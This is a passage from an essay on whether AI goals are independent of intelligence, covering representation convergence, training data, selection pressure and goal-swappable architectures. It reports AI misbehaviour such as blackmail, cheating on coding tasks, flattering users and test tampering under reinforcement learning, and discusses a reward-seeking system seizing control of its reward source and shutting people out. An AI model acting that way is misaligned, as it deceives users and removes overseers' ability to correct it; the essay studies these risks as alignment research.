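Here $e_x$ is the encoder's output for input $x$, and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the anchors. Rotating or rescaling the whole space leaves $r_x$ unchanged.

This let them join parts of separately trained models without further training. In one test, a decoder trained on English Amazon reviews to tell good ratings from bad scored about 90 out of 100 with its own English encoder. It scored 83 with a Spanish encoder it had not been trained with and 66 with a Japanese one, compared with 44 and 49 when they joined the parts without anchors. In a harder test, they joined four image networks to each other's decoders on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The decoders scored between 73 and 82 with their own encoders and between 31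 and 62 with the others. So the networks had a lot in common, but much of what each had learned did not carry over.

The second study first appeared as *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021), by Li, Tan and colleagues. Pope cites the journal version, *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True* (2023), and describes it as training an ImageNet classifier with only 40 parameters out of nearly 30 million. In the 2021 version, those numbers come from CIFAR-100, a set of much smaller pictures. The researchers trained each network normally for 50 or 100 passes through the data and saved its weights after every pass. They then found the 40 directions that accounted for most of the change in the weights, reset the network to its starting weights and retrained it, changing the weights only along those directions. A network with 28.5 million weights got 70.2% of the test pictures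 right, compared with 68.9% after normal training. On ImageNet, they used 120 directions, and a different network got 69.7%, compared with 69.8% after normal training.

Pope infers that this technique would produce a manifold of possible minds with an intrinsic dimension of 40 or less. But the 40 directions came from an ordinary training run that began at the same starting point. A run from another starting point could have its own 40 directions and end somewhere else. Li and colleagues showed that one path through the space of weights is nearly flat, but did not compare where different paths end.

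An earlier method avoids this problem and gives a result that is rather awkward for Pope. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension* (2018) describes training a network within a random subspace of its possible weights and enlarging that subspace until good solutions first appear. Li and colleagues report that a network with 62,006 weights needed about 2,900 dimensions to reach 90% of its usual accuracy. A random subspace with so few dimensions will normally contain no good solutions unless they form a very large set, in this case one of roughly 59,000 dimensions. Needing few dimensions therefore means that a great many settings of the weights work well. Many of them may behave identically, but the experiment can't establish that.

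*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* gives a further reason for caution. It examined a different small subspace, the directions in which the training loss curves most steeply. When the researchers confined gradient descent to those directions, the loss stopped falling.

### Whether different kinds of model converge

Pope limits his conclusion from the two studies to models with similar training. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours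 in the vision model matched its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Better language models had more matches with vision models.

They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world, in which some learners that are trained to recognise what occurs together end up measuring the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ by

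$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

plus a constant. This is how much more often $a$ turns up near $b$ than it does in general. If pictures and words each recorded every event exactly, the probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Real captions leave a lot out, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. The highest agreement they measured between vision and language was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance gives about 0.01, and they leave open whether 0.16 is a lot.

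Later tests suggest that AI models converge less as they improve than they first appeared to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for the fact that large models can look similar by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the upward trend in several overall measures of similarity. Better models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

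Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that even the neighbours matched partly because the original test had only 1,024 items. If a collection contains only one other car, both models will pick it as a car's nearest neighbour. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, although better at reasoning, had stopped moving closer to vision models, contrary to the 2024 trend.

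*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) responds that some of this collapse is an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, which makes it harder for two models to agree on them. That is true, but Koepke and colleagues had also enlarged the collection for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, and agreement within those pairs was still between 0.35 and 0.62. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text seem to learn the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

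These results weaken Pope's argument less than they weaken the Platonic hypothesis. The systems he has in mind learn mostly from the same human text, and language models resemble each other closely. Koepke and colleagues tested six language models from different families on captions for pictures within a single category, and the models' results for which captions were most alike were closely correlated, at 0.94 to 0.98. The gap between vision and language also fits Pope's expectation that differences come mainly from data.

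Huh and colleagues mention another explanation for convergence. Researchers often want systems that think like humans and favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Some of the similarity may therefore come from what researchers chose to try, in which case the resemblance between brains and language models is weaker evidence for the claim that few other learning processes would work. Huh and colleagues also restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a system that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

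Nearly all of this evidence comes from models of still images and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored whether models also converge in how they predict the effects of actions, although an agent relies on those predictions to pursue a goal.

### Goals with more data behind them

Pope has a separate argument about goals, which doesn't depend on representations. Yudkowsky's example of a hard alignment task was getting an AI to make a strawberry identical to an existing one down to the level of its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that nobody could bring up a human being to care about copying one strawberry and nothing else. A training method that could instill such a goal would be unlike the one process that we know can produce human values, and there may be no such method.

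Pope also thinks the strawberry example assumes that training methods should work equally well for every goal. In deep learning, he argues, success at instilling a tendency roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. There are many examples of people acting on human values, supervising AI systems and writing about alignment, and of chatbots being helpful and honest, but approximately none of people duplicating strawberries. He concludes that it should be vastly easier to train an AI to act on ordinary human values than to care only about strawberries. If someone needed a strawberry duplicated, Pope would train an AI on broad aims such as following instructions, doing science and not disrupting things, then have it work on the problem under human supervision. That AI would have many values besides strawberries. He is glad that some goals are harder to instil, because he doesn't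 want anyone to have a technique that easily turns a language model into a paperclip maximiser.

If Pope is right, some goals are much easier than others to instil in systems trained on human data. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis could still hold across all possible designs, since somebody might directly specify a system that copies strawberries. Value loadability would be doubtful for deep learning, because developers could not choose freely among goals with very different amounts of data behind them. Implementation dependence would still hold, because training would favor whatever people have demonstrated often, good or bad, and human text is also full of greed, revenge and deceit.

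The limit also isn't fixed. Pope himself mentions methods in which language models rewrite their own training data, and a capable model could presumably write a million stories about someone devoted to copying strawberries. It is harder to say whether training on them would produce the devotion or only a talent for telling such stories. The same doubt applies to the human examples, because demonstrations show a system how people behave, and several goals may fit that behaviour.

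### From similar representations to similar goals

Two systems can represent the world in almost the same way and still have different goals. A chess program with its scoring rule reversed predicts positions as well as before but steers towards the ones it used to avoid. A test that compared only how the two versions represent positions would find them identical.

Trained models need not have such a neat division, but experiments by Moschella and colleagues show something similar on a small scale. The same pretrained image encoders worked with one set of decoders that sorted pictures into 20 broad classes and another that sorted them into ImageNet's finer categories. The representations therefore did not determine which task the whole system performed.

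*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem. Suppose an inner state responds to horses, and also to cows on a dark night. Philosophers ask what makes it represent "horse" rather than "horse or cow at night". Similarity scores can't determine this, or whether a feature in a language model represents "helpful" or "likely to win approval".

Humans have nearly identical brains and learn in much the same way, but they disagree about religion, animals and money, and a few of them enjoy cruelty. Pope can reply that most of this variation comes from what people experience, and that developers choose what their systems learn from. He can also argue that a shared understanding of the world is useful even if it doesn't determine a system's goal, because a system that already has a good concept of human welfare needs only a small change to start caring about it. Our ancestors,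 by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not give them a desire for it.

That reply seems to me right about human welfare, but it applies equally to goals nobody wants. A system with a good concept of suffering would need only a small change to make it avoid suffering, and about as small a change to make it cause suffering. Pope's optimism is justified only if training also makes the right change reliably. The data argument somewhat supports this, but the similarity of the representations does not.

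### A recent defence and the replies to it

The closest recent statement of this position is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize. They argue that gradient descent is much more like the learning a person does in a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. Children who grow up in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too. Barnett and colleagues say that, in that sense, you do get what you train for.

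Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour by AI systems as a sign of alien drives. Among other cases, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues point out that humans do all of these things, and argue that the list fits a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody would take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

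This is a good criticism of the list as evidence for alien drives. But the theory of human drives isn't easy to refute either, because almost anything a system does after training on human text will resemble something that some human has done. Better evidence would be behaviour that people don't share. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some when they point out that models act very strangely when users feed them specially constructed inputs. Barnett and colleagues set this aside because they see no reason to expect that a superintelligence will face inputs selected to make it fail. Pope, however, expects some users to try such inputs on any model that developers deploy.

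In the comments on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum version, one reader objected that it is unfair to demand observations if the behaviour in question would appear only in very capable systems. That answers the complaint about missing evidence, but it also means the prediction can't be tested until such systems exist. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction. People's preferences differ, and a single superintelligent human could well be a disaster for everyone else, so an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous. I think this second reply is more damaging to the essay's argument. The example of lending at interest shows that upbringing predicts values, but also that two cultures can bring up very similar brains to hold opposite views. Even if AI systems fall within the human range, their values could still be anywhere in it.

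### Premises under strain from reinforcement learning

Pope's comparison with the brain included "a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning". Developers now use far more of it, which gives reason to doubt several of his premises.

Reinforcement learning weakens the premise about human text most, because a growing part of a model's training data now consists of its own attempts, which no person wrote. It also weakens the claim about demonstrations, because it needs a score but no examples. It can strengthen a behaviour that nobody has ever demonstrated, provided the model comes across it and it scores well. A model that discovers that tampering with a test earns full marks can learn to do it without thousands of stories about people tampering with tests. The tendencies that are easiest to instil may then be the ones that are easiest to score, such as getting a program to pass its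 checks, and these can be quite different from the ones that human writing illustrates best.

Pope can answer that reinforcement learning usually begins with a model that has already learned from human text, so the model's first attempts will be fairly human. Brains also learn from rewards throughout life, and in 2023 he welcomed research that applied reinforcement learning throughout training because it brought AI closer to the brain. To avoid bad habits, he advised developers not to reward AIs for bad actions. He admitted that this is not easy, especially since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. This difficulty matters more as developers use more reinforcement learning.

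There is much less reason to doubt the premise that few learning processes work. Developers may all settle on similar reinforcement learning methods, training problems and scoring. Their systems could then remain similar to one another while all becoming less like humans.

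## The case that growing intelligence changes goals

Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about which goals training is likely to produce, but neither relies on the idea that becoming more intelligent would itself change what a system wants. Other writers think it would. Most of them agree with Bostrom that intelligence doesn't make a machine kind, but they doubt that a mind could come to understand the world far better and still want exactly the same things.

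### Goals that shift without converging

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor defends the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals, but that different agents can still end up wanting different things. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and "diagonality", the claim that goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that draws on her work, argues that goals tend to change because agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which the improvement doesn't affect.

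One of Taylor's arguments starts from limited computing power. An agent that always maximised expected utility would have consistent probabilities and preferences, but it would need far more computing power than any real machine has. Real agents take shortcuts, and weak ones often have inconsistent preferences. A stronger agent has a reason to make its preferences consistent, because others can exploit the inconsistencies, as with Geraschenko's circular preferences. Taylor concludes that it is awkward to combine low intelligence with very consistent preferences, or high intelligence with very inconsistent ones. If so, some combinations of intelligence and preferences carry an extra difficulty, and the strong form is false.

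This argument restricts the form of a goal much more than its content. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become consistent by giving up any one of the three preferences. Its ranking will then be A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B, depending on which preference it gives up. Intelligence gives the agent a reason to change but doesn't determine which ranking it ends up with. A wish for paperclips can be as consistent as a wish for human happiness.

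Taylor's preferred model of limited reasoning is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It runs a market in which more and more programs bet on the statements, and it settles each bet when a theorem prover proves or refutes the statement. Some statements can never be proved or refuted from the axioms, and their probabilities, like goals, can end up almost anywhere. But it is hard to know in advance which statements these are, and the algorithm keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit its other beliefs. If an agent's utilities were statements in the same system, its judgments about what is valuable would shift as it thought.

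A designer could try to keep the utilities outside the market. Taylor replies that simple attempts to separate beliefs from values have worked badly in theory, because a large enough search for good predictions can find a subprocess that pursues a goal of its own. This is a reason to distrust simple designs, but it doesn't show that every attempt to separate them must fail.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a stronger claim from the same starting point. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has $30^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences, far too many to examine. An agent in the real world has even more to consider, so it needs a way to judge what is relevant, and the paper argues that values provide one. It concludes that a system with one rigid goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities, and that orthogonality doesn't apply to language models,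 which learn human knowledge and human values together from the same text.

Chess programs are a problem for this argument, since they play far better than people with the single goal of winning. They learn which moves to focus on because doing so helps them win. However, a sense of relevance learned for one goal may be of little use for another, which could make the goal hard to change later. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, has also argued that keeping goals separate from skills has a drawback.

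### When the picture of the world changes

Taylor also argues that a goal has to be about something, and that a more intelligent agent will usually revise its picture of what exists. Suppose an agent wants as many fish as possible in a stretch of ocean, and counts whales as fish. When it learns some biology, it could decide that whales never counted, or that it had always cared about a wider class of swimming animals, and the biology doesn't determine which.

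We can write the agent's old goal as $U$, a score for states of the world as it used to describe them. To keep this goal, it needs a translation $f$ that takes each state $s$ in its new description back to a state in the old one. Its new goal is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(f(s))$$

and different translations give different goals. Taylor has looked at the existing proposals for finding $f$ and doubts that a satisfactory one exists. If she is right, goals and intelligence are correlated, because both are related to the agent's picture of the world.

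She also thinks that people who reflect more tend to revise their values. For example, someone might believe that their survival depends on keeping the same atoms. According to physics, two atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, and some people who learn this stop caring which atoms they are made of.

A defender of the strong form could answer that it is a claim about finished designs. A designer who already knew the right physics could write the goal in those terms, so the agent would never need to translate it. This is a good defence of the claim about the whole design space, but it is less helpful for trained systems, which start out knowing almost nothing and acquire their goals and their picture of the world at the same time.

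### Exchanging beliefs for values

Taylor's third argument is that beliefs and values can be exchanged for one another without changing behaviour. Suppose someone deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Having an umbrella is worth 8 in rain and 4 in sun, while not having one is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sun. The expected value is 6 with the umbrella and 5 without it, so the person takes it.

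A second person thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain.

| Person | Chance of rain | Umbrella: value in rain, in sun | No umbrella: value in rain, in sun | Expected value with umbrella | Expected value without |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | 1/2 | 8, 4 | 0, 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Second | 2/3 | 4, 4 | 0, 10 | 4 | 3.33 |

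The second person takes the umbrella too. Both expected values are two-thirds of what they were, so the order stays the same. This works for any decision. If we multiply the probability of each state of the world $w$ by some positive number $k(w)$, divide by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities still add up to one, and divide the utilities in that state by $k(w)$, then

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(a,w) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

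for every action $a$. Here $k$ is 2 for rain and 1 for sun, and $Z$ is 1.5.

Offering the two people a bet on the weather wouldn't distinguish them, because the second thinks rain is more likely but values winnings on a rainy day half as much. Giving them a forecast wouldn't distinguish them either. Suppose they hear a forecast of sun, which is four times as likely on sunny days as on rainy ones. The first person now puts the chance of rain at 1/5 and the second at 1/3. Both leave the umbrella at home, because the expected value of leaving it is higher than that of taking it, at 8 to 4.8 for the first person and 6.67 to 4 for the second.

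Taylor infers that because the orthogonality thesis is surely implausible for beliefs, it is also implausible for values, since a belief in one person can have the same effect on behavior as a value in another. She considers this argument weaker than the one from limited computing power, and it does have a gap. Suppose the second person checks the records, finds that it rains on half of all days, and corrects the probability to 1/2 without changing any utilities. The expected values are now 4 with the umbrella and 5 without it, so this person starts leaving it at home. The first person, whose probability was already 1/2, doesn't change behavior. Two agents that behave identically today can therefore behave differently once they learn more, depending on which part of them the learning changes. An objector can use this to insist that the part of an agent that doesn't respond to evidence is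 a real value, though Taylor doubts that advanced agents have such a part.

### What behaviour reveals about a goal

The exchange of beliefs for values takes for granted that both people choose sensibly. Without that assumption, it becomes much harder to work out what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward $R$, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy:

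$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even an observer who knows the whole policy, and so can predict everything the agent will do, can infer nothing about the reward. This is because, for any policy, one can define a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

If a chess player nearly always wins, three explanations fit every game she will ever play. She may want to win and be good at chess. She may want to lose but plan so perversely that she always picks the moves that serve that goal worst. Or she may want nothing and follow a fixed set of rules.

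People would normally choose the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help if simplicity means the length of the shortest program. The explanation that the agent wants nothing is about as short as any, since it contains little more than the policy itself. The perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs that cancel out. Program length depends on the programming language, so they claim this only for reasonable languages. An observer who wants to know the reward must therefore assume something about the agent that observation can't establish.

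The assumption matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Whatever a helper does, the result falls short of the best one under some possible reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

This supports Taylor's doubt that an agent's behaviour determines a unique set of values. The agent could still have a separate goal inside it, because someone who opened the program might find a readable table of scores. Goals may also be easier to identify in highly capable systems than in weak ones. If we assume that a system plans almost perfectly, we can rule out the perverse explanation, and observers can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by watching the system in many environments. That leaves open whether a system's goals change as it improves.

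### Competition between agents

Obliqueness doesn't determine where changing goals would end up, but the philosopher Nick Land thinks they have a direction. According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, Land believes that selection gives agents drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, whatever they wanted to begin with. In his view, this process ends with an agent that pursues more intelligence for its own sake.

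The essay defends a version of this view limited to agents that have to arise, survive, improve themselves and compete in complicated environments. It argues that, among these, agents whose goals naturally involve gaining intelligence and keeping options open should do better than agents whose goals don't. It accepts that odd minds are possible and that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it.

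A paperclip maximiser would have more work to do than a rival that wanted only to become more capable. It would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, keep caring about paperclips after learning that the desire was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. The essay compares this to carrying a translation layer between the world as it is and a rough human idea of bent wire.

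Even a small handicap could matter if the competition lasted long enough. A 5% handicap hardly changed the odds in Christiano's single race. But suppose two agents start with equal resources and multiply them by the same factor every round, except that one first uses 5% of its resources on paperclips each time. After 100 rounds, that agent has $0.95^{100}$ times as much as the other, or about 0.6%.

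The obvious reply is that the paperclip maximiser needn't spend the 5%. An agent with any goal can use the same means, as Yudkowsky argued about science, so a patient maximiser would keep pace by making no paperclips until the competition was over. The essay accepts that an agent can do this for a while, but doubts that its motives would survive long reflection and repeated changes in its picture of the world. That is a reason to expect some burden, but it doesn't show how large the burden would be. If it is very small, selection would mostly favour patience, which is compatible with almost any goal.

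A system with a simple goal could also end the competition by improving quickly, defeating its rivals and then stopping anyone else from developing. The essay calls this the real crux, but argues that keeping such a position would be extremely demanding, since the winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. These are again reasons to use intelligence, and a paperclip maximiser could use it to protect its paperclips. The essay also argues that it is contradictory for a system to be reflective enough to conquer the world and never notice that its goal came from training. But the system could notice this and keep the goal anyway, just as most people know that evolution gave them their love for their children and love them no less.

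Selection doesn't always favour intelligence, either. One commenter on the essay pointed to ants, which are very successful because they suit their surroundings. If small AI agents could copy themselves using very few resources and adopt useful tricks from one another, many simple ones might defeat a few clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

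The essay offers human history as weak evidence. An urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the cosmic microwave background, and a desire for status led them to build rockets and develop abstract mathematics. These are good examples of goals broadening as people's understanding grew, but they are worse evidence that goals all change in a single direction, because people have also used their growing powers to make better films and ice cream.

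To its credit, the essay lists results that would count against it:

- More capable models keep their literal training targets perfectly through large changes in how they understand the world.
- Systems that modify themselves protect the goals they inherited and don't drift towards expanding their options.
- Agents that seek intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
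- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs.
- A single dominant system locks in a simple goal before selection can act.

Some of these tests can't distinguish Land's view from Taylor's. If models failed to keep their literal training targets, their goals would be changing, but perhaps not towards anything in particular. A contest between agents that seek intelligence and agents with narrow targets would be more informative. It would have to last a long time and include patient agents with narrow targets, since those should keep up if the reply is right.

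### Changing a goal to influence others

An agent might also deliberately change its goal so that other agents treat it better. Bostrom allowed for this as an exception. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that the exception could be large and that the changes would depend on the agent's intelligence.

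One example is a negotiation in which two agents have to divide 100 dollars and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them visibly changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than 80 dollars, the other will probably let it have 80. The agent has reason to make this change because it expects to do better by its old goal afterwards. If both agents change themselves this way, neither gets anything.

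A series of such changes can leave an agent with a goal far from its original one. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both things equally. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Since both now value thumbtacks, they may agree for the sake of the extra thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximiser would then want to get rid of paperclips, having agreed to each change along the way. Miller and colleagues suggest that a careful agent would guard against this by making only changes that are acceptable under all its past goals.

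How much an agent's goals change depends on how many rivals it has and how powerful they are. If it is by far the most powerful agent, Miller and colleagues think the orthogonality thesis applies in full. If it has a few strong neighbours, it will probably change its goals somewhat. If it has many equal rivals and would die if it fell slightly behind, it may have to give up nearly all its original goals, and the survivors could all end up with almost the same goal. Miller and colleagues take this to refute only the claim that goals and intelligence can be freely combined in every environment. The argument also requires that agents can at least partly see one another's goals, since no agent would reward a change it couldn't detect.

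### Judging one's own goals

Müller and Cannon expect growing intelligence to change goals because general intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals. Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that they think the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They argue that a system with general intelligence could reason about ethics, so it should be able to realise that killing everyone to make paperclips would be wrong. They ask why a machine clever enough to think of robbing a bank to win a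 game of Go would not also consider whether winning was worth it.

Häggström agrees that it could think about this, and sometimes might. But, like Gandhi considering the pill, it would judge any new goal by its present one. If a Go-playing machine wondered whether killing everyone was bad, it would be asking whether killing everyone led to fewer wins. If it didn't, the machine would correctly answer no. Häggström therefore expects such systems to revise their final goals rarely, except in bargaining situations like those above. He suggests that humans change their goals more easily in part because they are confused about what they want.

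Defining intelligence to include having reasonable goals wouldn't do much to support the case that growing intelligence changes goals. As Arbital points out, a machine that could build vast structures around stars would be just as powerful if philosophers didn't call it intelligent.

Häggström admits his argument assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible, which moral realists might deny. A moral realist thinks there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. Some realists argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover these truths, as it would discover those of mathematics, and would lose interest in paperclips. For this to happen, moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must be enough to make it act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical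 of it, but doesn't rule it out.

Even if growing intelligence does change a machine's goals, humans might not survive. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. If that were true, a machine that acted on it would have a strong reason to rearrange all matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Why most links would be bad news

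Selection might operate inside a single agent as well as between agents. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano imagined a powerful agent with many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. An agent with a definite goal would have to keep suppressing them. One that wanted only to reproduce and gain influence might be able to spend less effort suppressing them and let competition among them change its character. Christiano was unsure, because any agent might need to suppress such processes to behave competently at all.

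He also thought that some efficient methods might work only for goals about sense data. One machine may have the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, while another has the goal of making its thermometer read 20. Both will normally heat the room, but only the second could meet its goal by warming just the thermometer. Training a system on the reading is easier, because the reading is available at every step and can be compared with a target. If redirecting these methods towards the room itself took a constant fraction of a system's resources, the handicap wouldn't shrink as the system grew, and the thesis would fail Christiano's strict test of efficiency.

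A complicated goal might be a disadvantage for another reason. If a system uses only a billionth of its storage and internal communication to describe its goal, its smaller parts will have to work with little information about what the whole system is for. A system with a more complicated goal would have to do at least slightly more to keep its parts working towards it. Christiano offered these only as possibilities, and thought it mattered more how little anyone understood such systems.

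He expected most plausible failures of orthogonality to be bad news, perhaps very bad. He thought human values were much more likely than a goal like making paperclips to be incompatible with high capability. Human values are complicated, they concern people rather than sensor readings, and they include things like fairness and friendship that don't always help an agent gain influence. Each of the possibilities he considered would therefore put a system with human values at a disadvantage. Developers who insisted on human values would get a weaker system and might lose to less careful competitors. Meanwhile, a system that cared only about its reward signal would have a reason to seize control of whatever produced the signal and keep people away from it.

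If the strong form is true, by contrast, a paperclip maximiser is possible, but so is an equally capable AI that cares about people. If Land's view applied to almost every feasible method, it would amount to pragmatic inevitability, and the inevitable goal would have no special place for humans.

Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths can settle. They can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but all lead to the same place if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. Between these extremes, there could be a moderate number of places to settle. Developers then couldn't choose a goal freely, but they could try to start a system with a goal that would move towards a good one. This would work only if at least one of those places is good for humans, and Christiano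 worries that none of them may be.

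## Which architectures allow a goal to be changed without relearning skills

Developers who find that a capable system has the wrong goal would like to replace the goal and keep the skills. Beren Millidge argues that this is often hard, more because of engineering than because of the nature of intelligence. He distinguishes independence at design time, which means somebody could build a system for any goal, from independence at run time, which means a running system can switch between arbitrary goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns only design time. Millidge thinks full independence at run time is possible but would take a lot of resources.

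### Moving the reward in a corridor

Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 3. The episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5, and entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so the reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each move before the move into cell 5.

If the agent goes right, it earns the reward on its second move, which makes that choice worth 0.9. If it goes left first, it has to come back and earns the reward on its fourth move, so that choice is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. An agent that learns by trial and error can store such values in a table:

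| Cell | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

This agent doesn't need to know where any move leads. It looks up two numbers and picks the move with the larger one.

Now someone moves the reward to cell 1. The table's entries for moving right are still larger, so the agent walks to cell 5 and earns nothing. More experience will help only if the agent sometimes tries the move with the smaller entry. Otherwise it will never find the new reward, because the entry for stepping from cell 2 into cell 1 is 0, and under the usual learning rule the entry for moving right from cell 2 shrinks but never reaches 0.

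A planner stores a map of where each move leads and a separate record of which cell contains the reward. When the reward moves, someone updates the record and the planner recomputes. Moving left is now worth 0.9 and moving right 0.729, so it goes left. The map of the corridor is still correct. This is a factored architecture, in which the world model, the planning procedure and the goal are separate parts that a designer can swap. The value table is unfactored because every entry depends on both the layout of the corridor and the location of the reward.

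The planner's flexibility requires extra computation each time it acts. The table takes a long time to learn, but each decision then needs only one comparison. From cell 3, a simple planner has to work out where four two-move sequences lead. In a realistic environment, as in chess, the number of sequences soon becomes far too large to check, so planning takes a lot of computation even for planners that skip most of them. Training a table or a network to give the answer directly does most of this computation in advance.

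The planner also has to store information that its present goal doesn't require. An agent that only has to reach cell 5 can follow the rule "move right" and needs no map. The difference is small in a corridor but large in a city, where a commuter can manage with one route but a taxi driver has to know thousands of streets. Millidge concludes that we should neither expect full independence at run time by default nor treat it as an ideal. If a system has one task, or a few similar ones, it makes sense to give up flexibility for speed.

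None of this counts against the orthogonality thesis, because a designer could train a table for cell 1 with as little compute as the table for cell 5, and the two agents would be equally skilled. An unfactored design also doesn't make a bad goal less dangerous in the environment where the system learned it. But a developer who discovers the bad goal late may have to repeat much of the training.

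Millidge's argument is weaker for systems that must do many things. A system sold for tax advice, programming and biology already has far more knowledge than any one of those tasks requires, so making it serve one more goal may take little extra training.

### Designs between the table and the planner

End-to-end reinforcement learning can make it hard to change a goal without relearning skills. Developers train a single network to turn observations directly into actions or value estimates, using only the reward. As Millidge points out, such a network learns about its surroundings only what helps it earn that reward. It may never have learned things that matter only for another goal, and would have to learn them when the goal changes.

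Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a partial separation. They describe each step by a list of features $\phi$, and assume that the reward for the step is a weighted sum of them:

$$r = \phi^\top w$$

The weights $w$ represent how much each feature is worth, and so they represent the goal. For a given policy $\pi$, the agent learns the successor features

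$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \phi_{t+i} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. These are the amounts of each feature that the agent can expect, with later amounts counting for less, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The value of the action is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

When the goal changes, the agent puts in the new weights and gets the new values immediately.

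In the corridor, the features could be "enters cell 1" and "enters cell 5". Moving the reward from cell 5 to cell 1 changes the weights $w$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. If the agent has learned successor features only for always moving right, their values at cell 3 are $(0, 0.9)$ for a move right and $(0, 0.729)$ for a move left. Both moves are worth 0 under the new weights, so the agent can tell that its old policy now earns nothing, but not which way to go.

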